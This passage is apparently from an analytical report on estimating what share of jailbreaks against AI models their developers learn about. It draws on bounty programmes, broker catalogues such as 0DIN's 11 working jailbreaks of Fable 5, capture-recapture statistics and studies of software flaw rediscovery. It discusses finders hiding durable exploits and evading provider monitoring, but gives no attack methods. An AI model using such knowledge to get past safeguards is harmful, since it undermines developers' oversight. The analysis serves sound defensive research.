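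Government institutes can find exploits that a company's own staff overlook, partly because they test models from several developers and can try a method that worked on one company's model on another's. They can also test patches. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic added the classifier for Amazon's technique, though the published verdict that both versions were extraordinarily strong comes from Anthropic's announcement.

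After rediscovering an exploit, a developer can search its stored conversations for other people who used it. A match may show how long the exploit has been in use and what people have done with it. If there is no match, the exploit may be new, or its users may have zero-retention accounts or have last used it more than 30 days ago.

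## What share of discovered exploits do developers learn about?

Nobody appears to have measured the share of discovered exploits that developers learn about. A developer can count the exploits it knows about, but to calculate the share it would also need to know how many others people have kept private. The nearest evidence comes from a broker's test of its own catalogue and from two studies of ordinary software flaws. None of it gives the share directly, and using it requires first deciding what to count.

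### What to count

If a finder changes "novel" to "film script" in a working prompt and it still works, the two versions could count as one exploit or two. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts and used an algorithm to find 131 groups of similar texts among them. A developer that had seen one prompt from each group would know of nearly every exploit if each group counts as one, but fewer than a tenth if every prompt counts separately.

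*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which is not about jailbreaks, shows how much the choice of grouping can affect a count. The researchers grouped short pieces of text by the words they shared. With the strictest grouping, almost every new item counted as a new kind, however many they had already collected, so the total appeared to have no limit. A developer that counted every wording of a jailbreak separately would also see no apparent limit to the number of jailbreaks.

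A more practical rule is to treat two prompts as one exploit if the same patch would stop both, but nobody can apply that rule to a prompt the developer has never seen. An exploit for one model also can't automatically count as an exploit for another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even models with the same training can fail on different prompts.

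People must also agree that the model has failed. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers, because there are too many for people to read. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that human annotators confirmed only about 60 per cent of the failures marked by one such judge. In a larger check of 150 models, the figure for one set of prompts was 48 per cent. At 60 per cent, a model that seems to fail half the time actually fails about 30 per cent of the time. Franco (2026), who tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, counted a jailbreak only if at least two of three judge models confirmed it.

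Nobody disputed what Fable 5 had done, so better judges would not have settled the argument over Amazon's report. According to Axios, Anthropic told officials that the model's behavior did not show a flaw in its safety systems. Willison reproduces a passage from The Atlantic in which Katie Moussouris calls it "the model working as intended". On that view, Amazon had not found an exploit for Anthropic to learn about. Anthropic's draft severity scale could also reduce the count of exploits, since it rates a jailbreak as merely informational if other tools already give an attacker the same help.

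Developers can learn that an exploit exists, see an example of its output, or get a method they can reproduce. In July, Pliny announced an exploit without giving Anthropic an example or a method. His screenshots in June gave Anthropic examples of output. Participants in Anthropic's first large bounty test submitted methods through HackerOne, where Sharma and colleagues received 113 jailbreak reports.

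Here, a developer has learned of an exploit only once it has the method, because it usually needs the method to make and test a patch. Many people can therefore know that a model is vulnerable while its developer still counts as uninformed. The date also matters, because a developer that receives the method after a year counts as uninformed until then.

### A formula for the share

A developer can learn of an exploit because the finder publishes it, because the finder reports it, or because the developer catches someone using it or finds it independently. Let *p* be the fraction of exploits that finders publish, *r* the fraction of the rest that they report, and *d* the fraction of the remainder that the developer detects or rediscovers. The share it learns about is then

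*p* + (1 − *p*)[*r* + (1 − *r*)*d*].

Nobody knows the real values, so this example uses the invented values *p* = 0.3, *r* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.25. Out of 100 exploits, finders publish 30 and report a fifth of the other 70, which is 14. The developer detects or rediscovers a quarter of the remaining 56, which is another 14. In total, it learns of 58 of the 100 exploits.

If a finder posts a method on a Discord server that nobody from the company reads, it belongs with the unpublished exploits, because the developer still doesn't know about it. A sale to a broker counts as a report only if the broker passes the full method on to the developer. An exploit that a finder reports in March and publishes in April should count in only one group.

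The formula also shows why a developer can't judge a bounty programme by the number of reports it receives. Suppose a new bounty persuades ten of the 30 publishers to report privately instead. Reports rise from 14 to 24, but published exploits fall from 30 to 20, and 56 still remain for the developer to detect or rediscover. The developer therefore learns of the same 58 exploits as before. The bounty may still be worthwhile, because strangers no longer get those ten exploits, but it raises the share the developer learns about only if it attracts people who would otherwise have said nothing.

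### Weak and durable exploits

The 58 per cent of exploits that the developer learns about may be mostly the unimportant ones. Finders have more to lose by publishing an exploit that would last a long time in private, and someone who uses such an exploit sparingly is hard to detect. The following numbers, also invented, account for both effects.

| | Weak exploits | Durable exploits |
|---|---|---|
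| Number found | 80 | 20 |
| Published (*p*) | 40% | 10% |
| Reported, of the rest (*r*) | 20% | 20% |
| Detected or rediscovered, of the remainder (*d*) | 25% | 10% |
| Share the developer learns about | 64% | 35% |

The developer learns of about 51 weak exploits and seven durable ones, so the overall share is still 58 per cent, but it misses 13 of the 20 durable exploits. If a weak exploit would work for three weeks in private and a durable one for 30, weighting each exploit by its working life lowers the share to 43 per cent.

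The overall share can rise without the developer learning anything more about the durable exploits. If a popular new model attracted more hobbyists and they found 160 weak exploits instead of 80, the share would rise to 61 per cent, but the developer still wouldn't know about the same 13 durable exploits.

A developer might prefer to sort exploits by the harm they make possible rather than by how long they last. A long-lasting prompt for erotic fiction matters less than a short-lived one that helps someone make a weapon. Either way, the developer needs to measure the share it learns about in each group separately, because a single average depends heavily on how many trivial exploits people find.

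### Estimating what is on neither list

*Estimating regional prevalence of chronic hepatitis C with a capture-recapture analysis* explains how ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. They catch some animals, mark them and release them, then later catch a second group and count how many are marked. If 40 per cent are, the first catch probably included about 40 per cent of the population. Medical researchers apply the same method to two lists of patients.

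The formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides the result by the number of cases on both. *An option for measuring maternal mortality in developing countries* used it to estimate deaths from the reports of two networks of village informants.

Imagine that a developer's bounty has produced a list of 40 exploits and that outside researchers have collected 30 from public forums, with 12 on both lists. Since 12 is 40 per cent of 30, the bounty seems to catch 40 per cent of exploits, and its 40 reports suggest a total of 100. The formula gives the same answer: 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Between them the lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different exploits, so 42 are on neither. (The match with the earlier 58 per cent comes from the choice of invented numbers and is not evidence for it.)

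Lists this short give only a rough estimate. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted version of the formula and calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval. For the two invented lists, this method gives an estimate of about 97, with an interval of roughly 65 to 129. The number of exploits on neither list could therefore be anywhere from seven to 71.

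The result also depends on recognising matches. If differences in wording led the researchers to miss four of the 12 shared exploits, they would count eight matches and estimate a total of 150. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, warns of a similar error: unknowingly counting a child twice would make the estimate too high. Matching exploits poses a further difficulty, because people may disagree about what counts as a single exploit.

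Capture–recapture assumes that the population stays the same between the two counts, that all its members are equally easy to catch, that marking them doesn't affect how easy they are to catch, and that the two counts are independent. Jailbreaks violate all four assumptions. New exploits appear and old ones stop working whenever a developer updates a model. Some are much easier to find than others. Reporting an exploit, which is equivalent to marking it, often leads to a patch, after which nobody else can find it working.

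The two lists are not independent, which can bias the estimate in either direction. People who submit to bounties also read the forums, and both lists will contain the tricks that are easiest to discover. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The Cambodian researchers had a similar worry, because the outreach workers who did the counting probably went to familiar places both times. Contracts make the overlap too small and the estimate too large. 0DIN buys only flaws that nobody has reported or published elsewhere, so on the day it bought them, its purchases should hardly overlap with the developer's list. If lists of 40 and 30 had a single exploit in common, the formula would give a total of 1,200, even if the real number were under a hundred.

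Statisticians can sometimes correct for two lists that influence each other by adding a third, but no number of lists can account for an exploit that could never appear on any of them. *Female sex workers population size estimation in Rwanda*, which used three sources, states that every member of the population must have some chance of being encountered. An exploit has no such chance if its finder uses it alone, never mentions it and escapes the provider's monitoring.

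Adding 60 exploits of this kind to the example leaves both lists unchanged, so the overlap is still 12 and the formula still gives 100. But the true total is 160, and the two lists cover only 36 per cent of it. With 600 secret exploits, they would cover 8 per cent, and the estimate would still be 100. The developer can use the calculation to estimate how many exploits the bounty and the forums have missed by chance, but not the number that finders have kept secret.

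### The share of misuse instead

A developer may care less about how many exploits it doesn't know about than about how often people use them. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) makes this distinction for ordinary software. Ten flaws in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

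One way to estimate the chance that the next user will meet an unreported flaw is to divide the number of flaws that appear exactly once in a set of user reports by the total number of reports. If many of the flaws in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that nobody has reported. A developer that studied 200 jailbroken conversations and found 30 exploits that each appeared only once would estimate that 15 per cent of further cases would involve an exploit it hadn't seen.

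Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate an upper bound, but this is true only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common flaws, the estimate from 50 reports averaged 8.1 per cent, slightly above the true average of 7.7 per cent. It was at least as high as the true figure in only 57 per cent of runs.

The method also needs a record of each time someone encountered a flaw, so a catalogue with one entry per exploit won't work. Only the provider of a hosted model has such records, and it can classify only the jailbroken conversations it has noticed. If it catches malware requests more easily than fraud, its sample will mostly cover malware. An exploit that always evades the monitoring will never be in the sample, so the method still can't account for it. A count of conversations also gives little weight to a rare exploit, even if its only user is trying to make a biological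 weapon.

### The 11 jailbreaks 0DIN already had

The jailbreak broker 0DIN has published the closest thing to a count of the exploits people already hold when a model is released. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, June 2026) reports that 0DIN tests its entire catalogue of known jailbreaks on every new model, and that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall regards 11 as a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing.

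Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so readers can't work out from these numbers what fraction of it still worked. 0DIN's disclosures page listed 859 public and hidden reports in late August, but that was two months later, and the total included flaws in other companies' products.

More importantly, Hall calls the 11 jailbreaks "previously known" without saying whether Anthropic knew about them. Anthropic may have requested all 11 full reports and not fixed the failures, or it may have had none of the reports and missed the failures, so the count doesn't show what share of these exploits it knew about.

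On 12 June, four days before Hall's post, Anthropic said that nobody had sent it even a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a concerning, harmful result, and that what it had received was either harmless or minor. This doesn't establish whether 0DIN had told Anthropic about its results by then, because Anthropic may have received them and thought them minor. Hall does not say how severe the 11 were or what an answer had to contain for 0DIN to count a jailbreak as successful.

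As with Pliny's screenshots, some of the answers may have come from Opus 4.8, which takes over Fable 5's sensitive requests. 91 of 0DIN's jailbreaks had worked on Opus 4.8. Hall doesn't say whether the testers checked which model had answered.

0DIN's post advertises its scanner and invites readers to request a trial, and customers are more likely to pay for testing if new models arrive with known holes. But Hall also credits Anthropic for the fall from 130 to 11, which someone trying only to frighten customers would not do. The decline is therefore more believable than the prediction that the last number will rise.

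Even a genuine decline could mean either that Anthropic received many of these jailbreaks and trained its newer models to refuse them, or that Fable 5's stricter classifiers block methods Anthropic has never seen. 0DIN could help tell which, because it should know which full reports Anthropic requested. If those jailbreaks stopped working much more often than the others, reporting probably made a difference. The two companies could also compare their lists and publish how many of the 130 Anthropic had known about. That would measure the share directly, but only for exploits whose finders were willing to sell them to a legitimate broker.

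### How often do people rediscover software flaws?

Researchers have at least measured part of *d* for ordinary software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, studied more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits used software flaws that had no public patch when their finders discovered them. The researchers checked how many of these flaws other people had since found and disclosed.

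Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the flaws in the collection in a typical year, compared with 0.87 per cent over 90 days and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after their initial discovery, though a quarter lasted less than a year and a half. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the overlap was small because people who collect exploits for private use look for different flaws, and use different techniques, from people who intend to disclose them.

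The researchers could not find any characteristic that predicted how long an exploit would last. Severe flaws were not more likely than minor ones to get a quick fix (The Intercept, 2017). The researchers had complete enough data on only 127 exploits, so they may have missed a pattern. But if people who find jailbreaks are equally bad at predicting which exploits will last, they can't hold back the durable ones as reliably as assumed in the table above.

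*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) got higher figures using a different measure, the share of disclosed flaws that somebody else also reported. It covered 2,679 flaws in four software projects, nearly all of high or critical severity. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system. The rate for OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, was only 3.5 per cent, but that figure is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

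Counting duplicates proved difficult even for flaws in identifiable pieces of code. In an earlier version of the study, Herr and colleagues relied on Google's labels for duplicates in Chrome, but some of these marked repeated reports from the same person or from Google's automatic testing system. After checking the records by hand, they lowered their estimate. Other duplicates are missing from the records. Two groups independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one. People also have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is public, so later rediscoveries go unrecorded.

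RAND's figures are closer to what the formula needs, because *d* concerns exploits that finders have kept private. Herr and colleagues started with disclosed flaws, which may be easier for others to find. Their paper contains a hint of this, since Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told them that its most severe flaws attracted duplicate reports 16.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.1 per cent for the next level down. But Herr and colleagues criticise RAND's dataset for being small and secret, which prevents other researchers from checking it. The data also came from a single group whose methods may have been unusual.

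If we keep the invented values of *p* and *r* and set *d* to RAND's 5.76 per cent, the overall share is 47 per cent. Using the Android rate of 21.9 per cent instead raises it to 56 per cent. A fourfold difference in the rediscovery rate therefore changes the share by only nine percentage points. Uncertainty about how many finders publish or report could easily matter more.

*d* is probably higher for jailbreaks of hosted models, because the provider can catch people using an exploit and jailbreakers tend to start from the same ideas at the same time. Jailbreakers are therefore more like Chrome's bug hunters, who often reported the same flaw within a week, than like RAND's private group. A jailbreaker who works on an unusual kind of failure, or whose method took months of specialist work, may be closer to the private group.

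However, a jailbreak has much less time to be rediscovered. It may last 20 weeks rather than 14 years, and RAND's rediscovery rate over 90 days was below 1 per cent. Applying a yearly rate to an exploit that lasts a few weeks will probably overestimate how often developers rediscover it before it stops working.

Ablon and Bogart also describe flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the surrounding code, without anyone recognising them as security problems. A jailbreak can disappear in the same way when a developer retrains a model for other reasons. In the formula, that exploit still counts as one the developer never learned about, even though it no longer works on the new model.
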